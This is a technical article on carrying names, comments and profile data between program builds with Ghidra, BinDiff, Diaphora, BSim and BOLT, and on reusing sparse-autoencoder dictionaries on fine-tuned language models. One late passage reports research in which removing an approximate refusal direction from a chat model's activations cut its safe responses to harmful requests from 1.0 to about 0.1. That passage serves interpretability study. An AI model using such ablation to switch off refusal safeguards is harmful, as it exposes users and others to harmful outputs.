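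### One function in Ghidra Version Tracking

In the example program in Ghidra's *Version Tracking Workflow*, the analyst has named one function `addPerson`. Its counterpart in the new build has only a placeholder name, `FUN_004011a0`, which Ghidra made from the function's address. Suppose the old build also has a function `addPet`, whose counterpart is `FUN_00401230`, and that `addPet` has the same instructions as `addPerson` but different operands (the registers, constants and addresses the instructions work on).

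The analyst starts a session in Ghidra, which stores the proposed matches and the analyst's decisions about them. Ghidra first checks that both programs are in a similar state of analysis, because poor disassembly causes missing and incorrect matches. The analyst then runs Ghidra's matching algorithms, called correlators, one after another, and the recommended order starts with the exact ones. The byte correlator pairs functions whose bytes are identical and occur only once in each program. The instruction correlator compares functions' instructions after masking the operands.

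Neither of them matches `addPerson`. Its bytes differ between the builds because the distances to the functions it calls have changed. With the operands masked, it is identical to `addPet`, so it is no longer unique. Another correlator handles groups of functions with duplicate instructions by proposing every possible pair. Here it proposes four, pairing each of the two old functions with each of the two new ones. Ghidra calls each pair an association and records its two addresses, its type (function or data) and the correlator that found it. Once the association has a score, Ghidra calls it a match.

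All four matches have a similarity score of 1.0, since the masked instructions are the same. They also have a confidence value, which according to Ghidra's *Version Tracking Program Correlators* is

$$c = \log_{10}\frac{10}{N}$$

where $N$ is the total number of matching functions in the two builds. With two in each, $N = 4$ and $c = \log_{10} 2.5 \approx 0.40$. A unique exact match has a confidence of 1.0, and duplicates always stay below 0.7. In a group of ten the value falls to 0, and in larger groups it is negative. The formula only counts candidates, so the two correct matches and the two incorrect ones all get 0.40.

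The analyst needs other evidence to choose between them, which can come from their callers. If the instruction correlator has already matched the function that calls `addPerson`, and the analyst accepts that match, Ghidra compares the references in the two callers. The old caller calls `addPerson` where the new one calls `FUN_004011a0`, so Ghidra proposes an implied match between those two functions. It does the same for strings and other data that both callers use. If several accepted matches lead to the same implied match, it collects votes, and the analyst can sort the table by votes.

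The analyst compares the code of the two functions side by side and accepts the match. Version Tracking allows only one-to-one mappings, so Ghidra then blocks every other match that involves either function. This rules out matching `addPerson` with `FUN_00401230` or `addPet` with `FUN_004011a0`, which leaves only the correct match for `addPet` in the group. Under the same rule, a function whose code is now in two places can be matched to only one of them.

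The new program changes only when the analyst applies the markup from an accepted match. Markup is Ghidra's term for the function's name, its parameters and return type, its labels, its data types and five kinds of comments. Each markup item has its own destination and status. The name always goes to the function's entry point. A comment in the middle of the function goes to the address of the corresponding instruction, which Ghidra sometimes can't determine. According to Ghidra's *Version Tracking Markup Items Table*, the item then has the status "No Address", and the analyst can enter an address or drag the comment to the right line.

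The analyst also chooses how transferred annotations affect existing ones. A transferred name can replace any existing name or only a placeholder, and a comment can replace an existing comment or be added to it. Ghidra can usually undo an applied annotation, but if a data type replaced several smaller items, Ghidra restores only the one at the destination address.

Users often have good reason to accept a match without applying all of its annotations. If both files still contain a function's name, the match is probably right, but the code may have changed so much that the comments no longer fit it. A shared name can also lead to a wrong match when one program has a short wrapper function with the same name as the real function in the other. Ghidra's developers recommend looking for large differences in length to catch these cases.

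Ghidra's developers are still refining these steps. Version 12.1, released in May 2026, fixes a bug in which Version Tracking failed to replace return and parameter types (Ghidra, 2026). It can also copy the structure of a class when an analyst transfers the signature of one of the class's methods.

### How a wrong match spreads

Suppose the analyst mistakenly accepts the match between `addPerson` and `FUN_00401230`. Ghidra then blocks both correct matches, since each shares a function with the accepted one. The only match left in the group is between `addPet` and `FUN_004011a0`, which is also wrong. An analyst who works by elimination will accept it, and the two names will be swapped.

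The error can then move down the call graph. If `addPerson` calls `newPerson` and `addPet` calls `newPet`, Ghidra proposes implied matches between `newPerson` and the counterpart of `newPet`, and between `newPet` and the counterpart of `newPerson`. Ghidra has an option to create implied matches automatically. Its developers consider this relatively safe after the exact one-to-one correlators, but after other correlators they recommend choosing implied matches by hand from the table of suggestions.

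Errors can also spread from a matched item to the functions that refer to it, because some correlators match functions by their references. These correlators use only accepted matches. For each function, Ghidra builds a vector in which every reference to an accepted match is a feature. The two halves of a match count as the same feature, so an old function and a new one become more similar if they refer to the same matched item. Rare references have more weight than common ones. References to unmatched items may add features that no other function shares, which lowers the similarity. Ghidra then compares the angles between vectors, takes the highest-scoring pairs and, by default, drops ambiguous ones.

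This works well when the accepted matches are right. In an example in the correlator documentation, loosening the settings produced many extra results, but the accepted matches blocked most of them and left only the correct pair for the function `print`. The mistake with `addPerson`, however, gives its callers in the old version a feature in common with the callers of `addPet`'s counterpart in the new version. Correct references should usually outweigh one false one, but a small function may have only one or two references in total. Since rare references have the most weight, a wrong match between two rarely called functions can decide the outcome for the few functions that call them.

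One way to check accepted matches is to let later correlators examine the same functions. Ghidra can skip these functions to save time and memory, but then the analyst won't see when another correlator would match them differently.

### Porting with BinDiff and Diaphora

BinDiff works inside IDA, a commercial disassembler. The analyst opens the database for the new build, compares it with the old one and imports the symbols and comments. According to the zynamics manual, one command transfers all the comments and the local and global variable names that BinDiff can associate between the two programs. The command overwrites local variable names in the new database, so an analyst who has already begun work on the new build can lose some of it. It is better to import before starting that work, or to import names and comments only for functions selected from the list of matches.

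BinDiff transfers a comment to the right instruction only if it has matched the basic blocks correctly as well as the functions. When its other block-matching methods fail and two matched blocks each have a single unmatched neighbour, BinDiff pairs those neighbours regardless of their contents. A comment can therefore end up on unrelated code even when the function match is right. Analysts can confirm matches by hand and rerun the comparison, and BinDiff then keeps the confirmed matches and reassigns the rest.

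Diaphora, an open-source plugin for IDA, does more to protect existing names. Koret, who published the tool in 2015, explains in *Diaphora* that it exports each program to a database and sorts the functions into best matches, partial matches and unmatched ones. One import option applies only to functions whose names begin with `sub_`, IDA's automatic prefix, so it skips any function the analyst has already named.

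Koret demonstrated it on `sqldiff`, a program that contains a copy of the SQLite database engine. He compiled SQLite with its symbols and compared the two files using IDA 8.2 and a preview of Diaphora 3.0. Diaphora matched 237 functions with a similarity ratio of 1.0 and nearly 1,000 with lower ratios. He imported all the perfect matches, then the partial ones with a ratio of at least 0.6. He chose 0.6 after briefly looking at some of the matches, so it is a rule of thumb based on one pair of files.

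In another of his examples, Microsoft patched a function in its JScript engine to test whether an old garbage collector is disabled instead of enabled. The machine code differs only in one conditional jump. The function's name still fits, but an analyst's comment beside that jump saying "runs only with the old collector" would now be false.

### How often the matches are right

Published tests of these tools differ mostly in what counts as a correct match. In *Version Tracking in Ghidra*, a walkthrough for the security company LRQA, Ford used the open-source firmware of the Prusa Mini 3D printer. He compiled version 4.0.3 with debugging symbols to imitate a fully annotated program. This gave him 2,927 functions with correct names and argument types. He compiled version 5.0.1 without symbols and stripped it, so all 4,869 of its functions had placeholder names. Each old function can match only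 one new function, so Version Tracking could have named at most 60% of the new ones.

Ghidra's automatic mode ran eight correlators and accepted the good matches. Ford had to change the settings first, because otherwise it would have transferred only the names, without the parameters and return types. He then judged the matches by comparing the decompiled code of the old and new functions side by side. He advises rejecting most matches with a confidence below 0, inspecting those between 0 and 1, and glancing over the rest. Small functions need more care, because a correct match can have low confidence. He also warns that the automatic mode sometimes accepts the wrong candidate when several conflict.

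Ford gives no count of matches or errors. He could have counted them by compiling version 5.0.1 again with symbols and comparing the names. Karamitas and Kehagias used debugging names to check their matches in this way in *Efficient Features for Function Matching between Binary Executables*. Their program describes each function by nine features, including the types of blocks in its control flow graph, its number of callers and the characters in its strings. It then matches functions by Flake's uniqueness rule, using these features in place of his three counts.

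They compared it with Diaphora, counting only what Diaphora classed as best matches and telling it to ignore function names:

| Files compared | Karamitas and Kehagias: correct | Wrong | Diaphora: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 4.4.1 and 4.4.40, same compiler | 32,958 | 0 | 32,726 | 71 |
| Linux 4.4.1 and 4.4.40, different GCC versions | 20,505 | 10 | 18,943 | 175 |
| Linux 4.4.40 twice, different GCC versions | 21,466 | 8 | 20,587 | 150 |
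| Firefox 41.0 and 44.0.2, main library | 79,395 | 1,966 | 73,638 | 2,774 |
| OpenSSH 7.0 (GCC) and 7.6 (Clang) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The Linux files have about 39,700 functions each. With the same compiler, the new program matched 83% of them across 39 maintenance releases. When Karamitas and Kehagias compiled identical source code with two versions of GCC, the program matched 54%, so the compiler upgrade reduced matches more than all the source code edits in those releases did. The OpenSSH comparison was meant as a stress test, with a different compiler and operating system, and both tools matched almost no functions.

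The Firefox result is the most worrying for annotations. Karamitas and Kehagias report an error rate of 1.2%, but they calculate it over all 168,113 functions in the older library. Of the matches their program proposed, 2.4% were wrong, compared with more than 3.5% of Diaphora's. An analyst who imported every match would have given the wrong name to about 2,000 functions with their program and nearly 2,800 with Diaphora. These were all supposed to be exact matches. The test did not measure errors for functions that changed between versions, where they are probably more common.

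These numbers depend on how they checked the names. They counted a match as correct if the two names were identical or similar enough, but C++ libraries contain many different functions with similar names. For Diaphora, they also counted as correct every match where either function had an automatic `sub_` name, because they had no easy way to check those. Diaphora may therefore have made more errors than the table shows.

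### Identifiers computed from a function's content

All these methods need the old and new builds at the same time. Another approach is to compute an identifier from the function's code and store the annotations under it. The same code in a later build produces the same identifier, wherever the linker has put the function. This method is mainly used to recognise library code, but it works equally well for functions that don't change between releases.

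Code has to be cleaned up before functions can be matched, because some bytes vary between programs. Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* explains that a simple checksum of a function fails for this reason, as does a byte comparison. FLIRT, which IDA has had since 1996, therefore marks the variable bytes as wildcards. NSFOCUS's *Function Identification in Reverse Engineering of IoT Devices* quotes the original design, which uses a function's first 32 bytes, with the variable ones marked, as its pattern. If two functions have the same pattern, FLIRT uses a 16-bit checksum to tell them apart. Hex-Rays has kept this scheme, and the newest signature format, version 11, adds names based on references.

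Lumina, also from Hex-Rays, is a server that stores names, types and comments under a hash of each function's masked bytes. Ghidra's equivalent for known library functions, Function ID, looks up hashes of their instructions. It needs an exact match, and Pen Test Partners' *Fuzzy matching with Ghidra BSim a guide* points out that a different processor target, compiler flag or preprocessor macro requires a new database.

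WARP is the version built into Binary Ninja, another commercial disassembler. It zeroes the instructions that depend on addresses, then computes an identifier for each basic block from the remaining bytes. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, WARP sorts the block identifiers by address and hashes them into one identifier for the function. The diamond-shaped function from the first section would have four block identifiers, which should all stay the same if the linker moves the function. If the developer changes the result from 42 to 43, one block identifier changes, and so does the function's identifier.

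Binary Ninja's *WARP* confirms that even a different register breaks the match. This loses some correct matches but also prevents some wrong comments from being transferred. In the earlier example of the enlarged buffer, WARP would normally treat the two functions as different and not transfer the outdated comment. However, if firmware is loaded at the wrong base address, WARP may treat ordinary constants as addresses and mask them, so the two functions could match.

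Collisions happen mostly because different source functions can compile to code that is identical once the tool masks the addresses, and a longer hash can't tell them apart. Binary Ninja's *Get Back To WARP* (2025) reports that the company's older tool, SigKit, consistently labelled C++'s `operator delete` (which frees memory) as `operator new` (which allocates it). WARP can separate such functions with constraints, such as which other functions they refer to. If several candidates remain, it leaves the choice to the analyst.

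Whether an identifier is unique also depends on what else is in the database. When Binary Ninja added more library functions to its signatures, the number of matches in one test program went down. The lost matches were all small functions with names beginning `Concurrency::`, and the company considers those names bogus. These functions had looked unique only because the database didn't yet contain others with the same code. A small database can therefore produce more matches than a large one and still be less accurate.

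BSim, another part of Ghidra, looks for similar functions rather than exact matches. Quarkslab's *BSIM explained once and for all* reconstructs the method from the source code of Ghidra 12.0. The decompiler first translates the function into a processor-independent language and removes unused results and stack bookkeeping. BSim then gives each remaining value a hash based on its size and the operation that produced it. In each of three rounds, it mixes in the hashes of the operation's inputs, so the final hash describes a small piece of the calculation. BSim adds similar hashes for the control flow, and all the hashes together form the function's feature vector.

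Two functions $A$ and $B$ can then be partly alike. Each feature $f$ has a weight $w(f)$, which is higher if the feature is rare in a large collection of functions or occurs repeatedly in this one. The similarity is

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{f \in A \cap B} \min\big(w_A(f), w_B(f)\big)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{f \in A} w_A(f)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{f \in B} w_B(f)^2}}$$

If both functions have five features of equal weight and share four of them, the similarity is $4/(\sqrt{5}\cdot\sqrt{5}) = 0.8$. An exact hash would give them different identifiers.

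According to Ghidra's *Introduction to BSim*, the vectors deliberately leave out constants, register names and data types. This lets BSim match a function even if the compiler has chosen different registers, but it also means that functions returning `a + 1` and `a + 2` have the same features. Very small functions are hard to tell apart because they have few features. Inlining or link-time optimisation can also change a function's features considerably. Ghidra 11.0 added a BSim correlator to Version Tracking. According to the documentation for ghidriff, a diffing tool built on Ghidra, this correlator also uses the call graph to resolve conflicting matches.

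| Identifier | Computed from | Changes that break or weaken the match | Functions that can collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIRT | First 32 bytes with wildcards, plus a checksum | A different instruction or register in the fixed bytes | Functions with the same pattern and checksum |
| Function ID | The function's instructions | Another processor target, compiler flag or macro | Functions with the same instructions after masking |
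| Lumina | The function's bytes, with addresses masked | Any change outside the masked parts | Functions that differ only in the masked parts |
| WARP | The bytes of each basic block, without address-dependent instructions | A changed register or constant, or reordered blocks | Short functions that differ only in the addresses they use |
| BSim | Pieces of data flow and control flow | Inlining and link-time optimisation, by degrees | Small functions, and functions that differ only in constants |

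Quarkslab tested two of these methods, Function ID and BSim, while choosing one for its own tool. Its *SightHouse automated function identification* describes a collection of 9,775 programs with 379,822 functions, compiled for several types of processor. Quarkslab stripped copies of these programs and used each method to restore the function names. Function ID had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.10, and BSim had 0.64 and 0.13. This means 18% of the names from Function ID and 36% of those from BSim were wrong, even though the database contained a copy of every function. Function ID took under three minutes, and BSim took about 48 minutes. Quarkslab chose BSim because it handles functions it hasn't seen before better and works with large database servers.

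Moving annotations between two builds is easier than this because each function has thousands of possible matches instead of hundreds of thousands. Exact and approximate methods can also be combined. In September 2026, Binary Ninja 6.0 introduced a feature that runs WARP and BinDiff on the same pair of programs and can transfer the annotations (Binary Ninja, 2026). *Binary Similarity (Experimental)* describes two presets for it. One lets the analyst review the matches before anything changes, and the other automatically applies the best-supported matches if their similarity and confidence are above adjustable thresholds.

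## When a function is split, merged or inlined between builds

The tools described so far look for one new function for each old one. But compilers and linkers can split, merge or inline functions, so one-to-one matching can fail for code as it does for neural network features that split.

If the compiler inlines a function at every call, copying its body into each caller, it usually drops the separate copy unless something else needs it. In outlining, the compiler moves some of a function's instructions into a new function, for example to keep rarely used error handling away from the main path. In identical code folding, the linker finds functions that have compiled to the same machine code, keeps one copy and directs every call to it.

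### A comment with three destinations

Suppose the diamond-shaped function from the first section is a helper that the analyst has named `getTimeout`. The analyst has also written the comment "default timeout in seconds" beside the instruction that sets the result to 42. The functions `connect`, `send` and `receive` all call the helper. In the next build, the compiler inlines it into all three and drops the original, although nobody has edited the helper's source code.

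The name now has no function to attach to. The comment could go in any of three places and is equally true in each. Ghidra's one-to-one rule allows the helper at most one match, and its three callers need their own matches, so the analyst would have to copy the comment by hand. The three inlined copies of the code may also differ. If `connect` always passes an argument that leads to the result 0, the compiler can delete the other branch there, along with the commented instruction.

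Inlining also makes the callers harder to match. Copying the diamond into a caller replaces one basic block with four, adds four edges and removes one call. If the caller's Flake signature was 12::19::7, it changes to 15::23::6.

Outlining can move a commented instruction into a function that didn't exist in the old build. Folding can leave one function with two possible names. For example, `rowCount` and `pageCount` may both return a number stored at the same offset, so the linker keeps only one of them. Each name is then correct for only some of the callers.

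### Measuring the problem with performance profiles

Performance engineers also have to move data attached to code locations from one build to another. Their data is a profile, which records how often each basic block and each jump ran. An optimiser uses the profile to place frequently executed code together, so the processor spends less time waiting for instructions. Large companies collect profiles from programs running in their data centres, so the profile always comes from an older build than the one they are about to release.

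BOLT, part of the open-source compiler project LLVM, applies this optimisation to finished executables. In *Stale Profile Matching*, Ayupov, Panchenko and Pupyrev (2024) call profile data stale if it is invalid for optimising the new build. BOLT stores profiles by function, and by default it discarded a function's entire profile if the number of basic blocks or jumps had changed. The percentage of stale data is the share of samples (individual observations of running code) that belong to such functions. A stale count can still be correct for code that remains in the new build.

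At Meta, 70% of the samples for one large service went stale between two weekly releases. For another service, over 92% were stale after three weeks. BOLT lost about two thirds of its benefit on the first service and nearly all of it on the second.

To find the cause, Ayupov and colleagues built the Clang compiler in several ways. When the build itself used no profile, only 12.8% of samples were stale after six months and 3,000 source changes. When it did use one, 83% were stale even between two builds of the same source code. The profiling step had run again before the second build, and small differences in its output can change the compiler's decisions. Switching off inlining reduced the figure to 28%, so inlining caused most of the staleness in this test.

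### From BMAT to flow inference

Wang, Pierce and McFarling published an early solution, a Microsoft tool called BMAT, in 2000. A related patent, *Methods for comparing versions of a program* (Wang, McFarling and colleagues, 2005), describes a procedure that pairs functions by name where possible and otherwise by hashes of their code. It then matches the basic blocks within each pair in seven passes, the first hashing nearly everything in a block and the last only the operations. If several blocks have the same hash, the procedure favors pairs whose preceding or following blocks already match. It also records the strength of each match, so an engineer can choose to transfer annotations only across strong matches. But it looks for blocks only inside the matched function, so it can't follow code that has moved to another function.

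*BEETLE*, by Moreira, Ottoni and Pereira, matches branches between builds by features such as their direction and type of instruction. On new versions of four large programs, profiles reused this way gave a speedup of about 8.00%, compared with 6.06% for BOLT's default mapping by relative address and 5.02% for block hashing.

Ayupov and colleagues returned to hashing but used the matches only as a first guess. Their method has a matching step and an inference step. BOLT first pairs functions by name, then compares the blocks inside each pair using three hashes:

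- The full hash covers a block's instructions and operands in order, plus the operations in neighbouring blocks.
- The strict hash covers only the block's own instructions and operands.
- The loose hash covers the set of different operations in the block, without operands or order.

BOLT tries them in this order. If several blocks share a strict or loose hash, it takes the one whose distance from the start of the function has changed least.

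The inference step fills in counts for blocks that have no match. In the paper's example, a function runs 400 times and makes three checks in a row. The first check fails 100 times, the second 150 times and the third 100 times, which leaves 50 successful runs. The new build merges the three checks' separate error blocks into one and also changes the final block. The hashes match the three checks, so their counts of 400, 300 and 150 carry over, but the error block and the final block have no counts yet.

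A program that enters a block also has to leave it. For every block $v$ between the entry and the exits, the counts $f$ must therefore satisfy

$$f(v) = \sum_{(u,v)} f(u,v) = \sum_{(v,w)} f(v,w)$$

where the sums cover the jumps into and out of the block. If 400 runs reach the first check and 300 reach the second, the other 100 must have gone to the error block. The second check sends another 150 there. Nothing determines how the last 150 divide, so the method splits them evenly. The error block gets $100 + 150 + 75 = 325$, close to the true count of 350, and the final block gets 75 instead of 50.

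Sometimes the carried-over counts contradict each other. The method then adjusts them as little as possible to make them consistent, weighting a reduction twice as heavily as an increase of the same size.

On five open-source programs, the method recovered 64–79% of the speedup from a fresh profile, compared with 15–45% when BOLT discarded stale data. Clang became 9.3% faster, compared with 11.9% with a fresh profile and 3.4% with the old approach. On three Meta services with 14–29% stale samples, the gains were smaller, from 0.2% to 0.6%, and the smallest was within measurement error. In a Clang test modelled on Beetle's, the new method gave an 18% speedup, while Beetle and BMAT had not exceeded 7%.

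Speed is a lenient test of an inferred profile, because a program still works correctly if BOLT optimises it with a wrong one. A stricter test measures how much of the execution flow the inferred profile assigns to the same jumps as a fresh profile. The overlap was 76–91%, so 9–24% of the flow was assigned to the wrong jumps. Comments also have no conservation law, so if an analyst had commented on the three old error blocks, the surrounding code could not show how to combine those comments in the new block.

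### Why BOLT needed many-to-many matching

Flow inference works inside one function and can't retrieve counts from another. Ayupov, in *[BOLT] Match blocks with pseudo probes*, gives the example of a function `foo` that calls `bar`. The compiler keeps both functions in the old build but inlines `bar` into `foo` in the new one. One-to-one matching gives `foo` its own old profile and leaves `bar`'s profile unused, even though `bar`'s code still runs.

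The planned solution is many-to-many matching, which would let `foo` use both old profiles. If the compiler has inlined `bar` into several functions, each of them could use `bar`'s profile. In the earlier example, `connect`, `send` and `receive` would all receive data from `getTimeout`. A comment can be repeated in each copy, but execution counts have to be divided among the copies. A draft of the change includes a scaling factor, presumably to divide the counts.

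BOLT needs a record of where the inlined code came from. The compiler can supply this with pseudo-probes, numbered markers that it adds to each function's blocks and keeps as metadata when it inlines the code. LLVM's *[BOLT] Add pseudo probe inline tree to YAML profile* adds a tree to each function's profile that records which functions the compiler inlined and at which calls. BOLT compares the old and new trees, then looks for the new block with the same probes. If the probes from one old block are now in several blocks, it chooses the block with the most of those probes. In LLVM's *StaleProfileMatching.cpp*, this step comes after exact hash matching and before looser methods, and it is off by default.

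Ayupov tested the probes with a Clang profile that was 10,000 source changes old. A large compilation took 429.5 seconds without BOLT and 384.5 seconds with BOLT and a fresh profile. With the old profile, it took 413.2 seconds using hashes alone and 409.7 using hashes and probes, so adding probes raised the share of the possible saving from about 36% to 44%. This version paired functions one to one. The many-to-many extension was under review in November 2025, when Panchenko (2025), in *[BOLT] Match functions with pseudo probes*, commented on the draft.

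### Wax and the use of source code

Bhuiyan, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Wax*, argue that comparing only machine code makes the problem unnecessarily hard, because a company that optimises its own program also has the source code and debug information. Wax first matches the files and lines of the two source versions. The debug information links instructions to lines, so Wax can limit its comparisons to instructions from matching lines. It then matches blocks by the instructions they share, even if inlining has moved a block to another function.

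Wax also compares the parts of a function's name separately, because comparing only the overall spelling can match the wrong function. Between two versions of the MySQL database, developers renamed `MYSQLlex` to `my_sql_parser_lex` and changed its parameter types. The earlier method matched `MYSQLlex` to `Query_block::save_properties` instead, because that function's full encoded name was closer in spelling. Up to 33.9% of the function samples in the five large C and C++ programs that Bhuiyan and colleagues tested had ambiguous names like these.

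Changes inside blocks prevented the earlier method from matching up to 34.8% of block samples, while blocks that inlining had moved to another function accounted for at most 4.5%. This is compatible with the 83% staleness in the earlier Clang test, because one inlining decision can make a whole function stale while most of its blocks stay where they were. The hashes can still find many of those blocks.

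The table gives the range of speedups across the five programs.

| Profile | Lowest speedup | Highest speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Stale, with the method of Ayupov and colleagues | 3.90% | 18.60% |
| Stale, with Wax | 5.76% | 26.46% |
| Fresh | 7.64% | 38.45% |

Wax achieved 65–93% of the speedup from a fresh profile, depending on the program. It needed up to 3.25 minutes and 48.4 GB of memory. Its matches are still one-to-one, so only one of the three copies of a block from `getTimeout` could inherit the old data.

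Bhuiyan and colleagues checked the matches indirectly, by comparing which functions BOLT classified as frequently executed with the stale profile and with a fresh one. For MySQL, Wax found 979 of the 1,231 functions classified that way with the fresh profile and wrongly added 106 others. The earlier method found 817 and wrongly added 99. This test can't detect a swap between two frequently executed functions, which would matter a great deal if names were being carried over instead of profile data.

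### When records can settle a match

Debug information allows a more direct check because it can record which function a piece of inlined code came from and where the call was. LLVM's *SampleProfileMatcher.cpp* uses such records to recover the original call. In the earlier example, a researcher could use them to trace all three copies back to `getTimeout`, mark each copy of the comment as right or wrong, and reject a match between the helper and some unrelated diamond-shaped function. The correct answer is a set of three places, but a one-to-one test would have to count it as no match or choose one of the three arbitrarily.

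Analysts of commercial software usually lack these records, because vendors strip them and keep the source code private. Researchers who test matching tools can use open-source programs instead, as Mengin and Rossi did. Compiler probes are available only if the developer enabled them.

Even when the records exist, optimisation can make them unreliable. Among the MySQL functions that Bhuiyan and colleagues inspected, the debug information indicated that 11 had moved to another source file, but only one had. For Clang, it indicated 20 moves, of which 2 were real. A single source line can also produce several basic blocks, so the line number alone may not identify the right one. These problems had little effect in the tests of Wax, which failed to match at most 0.04% of identical functions and 1–5% of identical blocks.

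Folding creates a different ambiguity because one address can have two correct names. The address isn't enough to determine which function the programmer meant at a particular call, but the source code there may be.

Debug records and probes connect each build to its own source code, but they don't record how the source changed between versions. If a developer rewrites `getTimeout` as two new functions, an analyst has to compare the old and new source to decide which new function should get the old name, and two careful analysts might disagree.

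## Reusing one feature dictionary on a fine-tuned model

A researcher studying a fine-tuned model can often skip the matching step that a new program build requires. The fine-tuned model's activation vectors normally have the same length as the original model's, so the original dictionary runs on them unchanged, and every feature keeps its index, decoder direction and label.

Applying the dictionary to a fine-tuned model never produces a visible error, because the encoder turns any vector of the right length into feature values. The researcher therefore has to check whether the dictionary still reconstructs the activations, whether each feature fires on the same inputs as before, and whether its label is still accurate.

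### A test for each question

To test reconstruction, the researcher runs the new model on some text, passes its activations through the old dictionary and calculates the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\sum \|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than using the mean for every token. The researcher can also replace the real activation with the reconstruction while the model runs and measure how much worse the model predicts the text. Both results need a baseline, ideally from a dictionary trained on the new model.

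To compare which features fire, the researcher runs both models on the same text, so every token has an old and a new activation. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active on a token in the two models, their overlap is $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. With 100 active features in each model and 50 in common, the overlap is $50/150 \approx 0.33$. The cosine similarity of the two vectors of feature values also takes into account how strongly each feature fires. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they have no active features in common.

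To test a label, the researcher mixes passages on which the feature fires with passages on which it doesn't. A judge then uses only the label to predict which are which. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge to score new labels in *DLM-Scope*. The judge predicted that one feature, labelled as responding to the lowercase letter "e", would fire on all 14 passages, but it fired on only four. Scoring an old label on both the original and fine-tuned models would show whether fine-tuning had made the label less accurate.

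These tests can give different results. A dictionary may reconstruct the new activations well by using different features. A feature also responds to the model's internal state and not directly to the text, so it may fire on new inputs while its label stays true in one sense. For example, if fine-tuning makes a model sarcastic, a "sarcasm" feature should fire on more prompts, and the label then describes the model correctly even though the prompts aren't sarcastic.

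### How well old dictionaries reconstruct new activations

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues ran an early test of this reuse in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). A base model has only learned to predict text, and a chat model is a base model fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each of three such pairs, they trained one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, at a middle layer. The table shows the results of inserting each dictionary into the chat model. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

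| Chat model | Loss without a dictionary | Loss with chat dictionary | Loss with base dictionary | Variance explained by chat dictionary | Variance explained by base dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 69.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 79.1% | −1,499% |

For Mistral, the base dictionary did almost as well as the chat dictionary. For Qwen, it gave a lower loss than the chat dictionary but explained less of the variance, so the two measures of reconstruction can disagree. For Gemma, it failed, and using the mean activation for every token would have been far more accurate. Kissane and colleagues traced the failure to an unusually large difference between the weights of the two Gemma versions.

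The table also leaves out fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly the start-of-text marker and some newlines, whose activations are extremely large. The base dictionaries reconstructed these activations very badly, and including them lowered the variance explained for Mistral to 32.2%.

Part of the loss in such tests comes from the change in text, not from fine-tuning. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths. Giving the base model chat conversations instead of ordinary text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations added another 2–3%. For the Qwen dictionaries, unexplained variance rose very little in either step, which the researchers attribute to conversations in the training data of Qwen's base models.

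How well a base model's dictionary works on the fine-tuned model can depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* tested this on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing left to right. The researchers trained dictionaries on the base and instruction-tuned versions with identical settings, then inserted both into the tuned model at six layers. The two dictionaries performed almost identically from layer 1 to layer 23. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base dictionary raised the loss much more than the tuned one did, especially while the model was answering instructions. A good result at a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary will work at the last layers.

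The old dictionary can also help limit what fine-tuning changes. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes a training method for image models that penalises adding or removing features. The original dictionary left at most 25% of the variance unexplained, both with this method and with an ordinary penalty on the size of the changes. But the feature penalty preserved more of the original active features, even though reconstruction was equally good with both methods.

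### Whether the same features fire

Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens whose activations changed most in fine-tuning, those with a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the base and chat models. These made up about 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth. The overlap between the two models' active features on these tokens was only 0.1–0.5. The dictionary still captured much of the change, since its reconstruction error was 0.3–0.7 times the squared distance between the old and new activations. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features fire instead of creating new ones. The overlap should be higher on ordinary text, since these figures cover only the most altered tokens.

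Refusal is the paper's main example. The researchers used one base dictionary at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B to rank features in the base and chat models by how much more they fire on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The two models' top 64 features had only five in common. The researchers combined the directions from the chat list to approximate a known direction that controls refusal. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations cut the proportion of safe responses to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1. Using the directions from the base list instead reduced it only to about 0.7.

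The old dictionary thus contained features that the chat model uses to refuse, but a researcher who had studied harmful instructions only in the base model would have picked mostly different ones. The dictionary's approximation of the true refusal direction was incomplete (cosine similarity 0.51), so this experiment can't rule out that fine-tuning also created something the dictionary lacks.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured how feature values change during training. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google chat model, on each of four tasks, using 50 examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the others. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2, Google's public collection for this model family. Each cell in the table gives the cosine similarity between activations before and after training, followed by the similarity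 between feature values in the largest dictionary, which has 262,144 features.

| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
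| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

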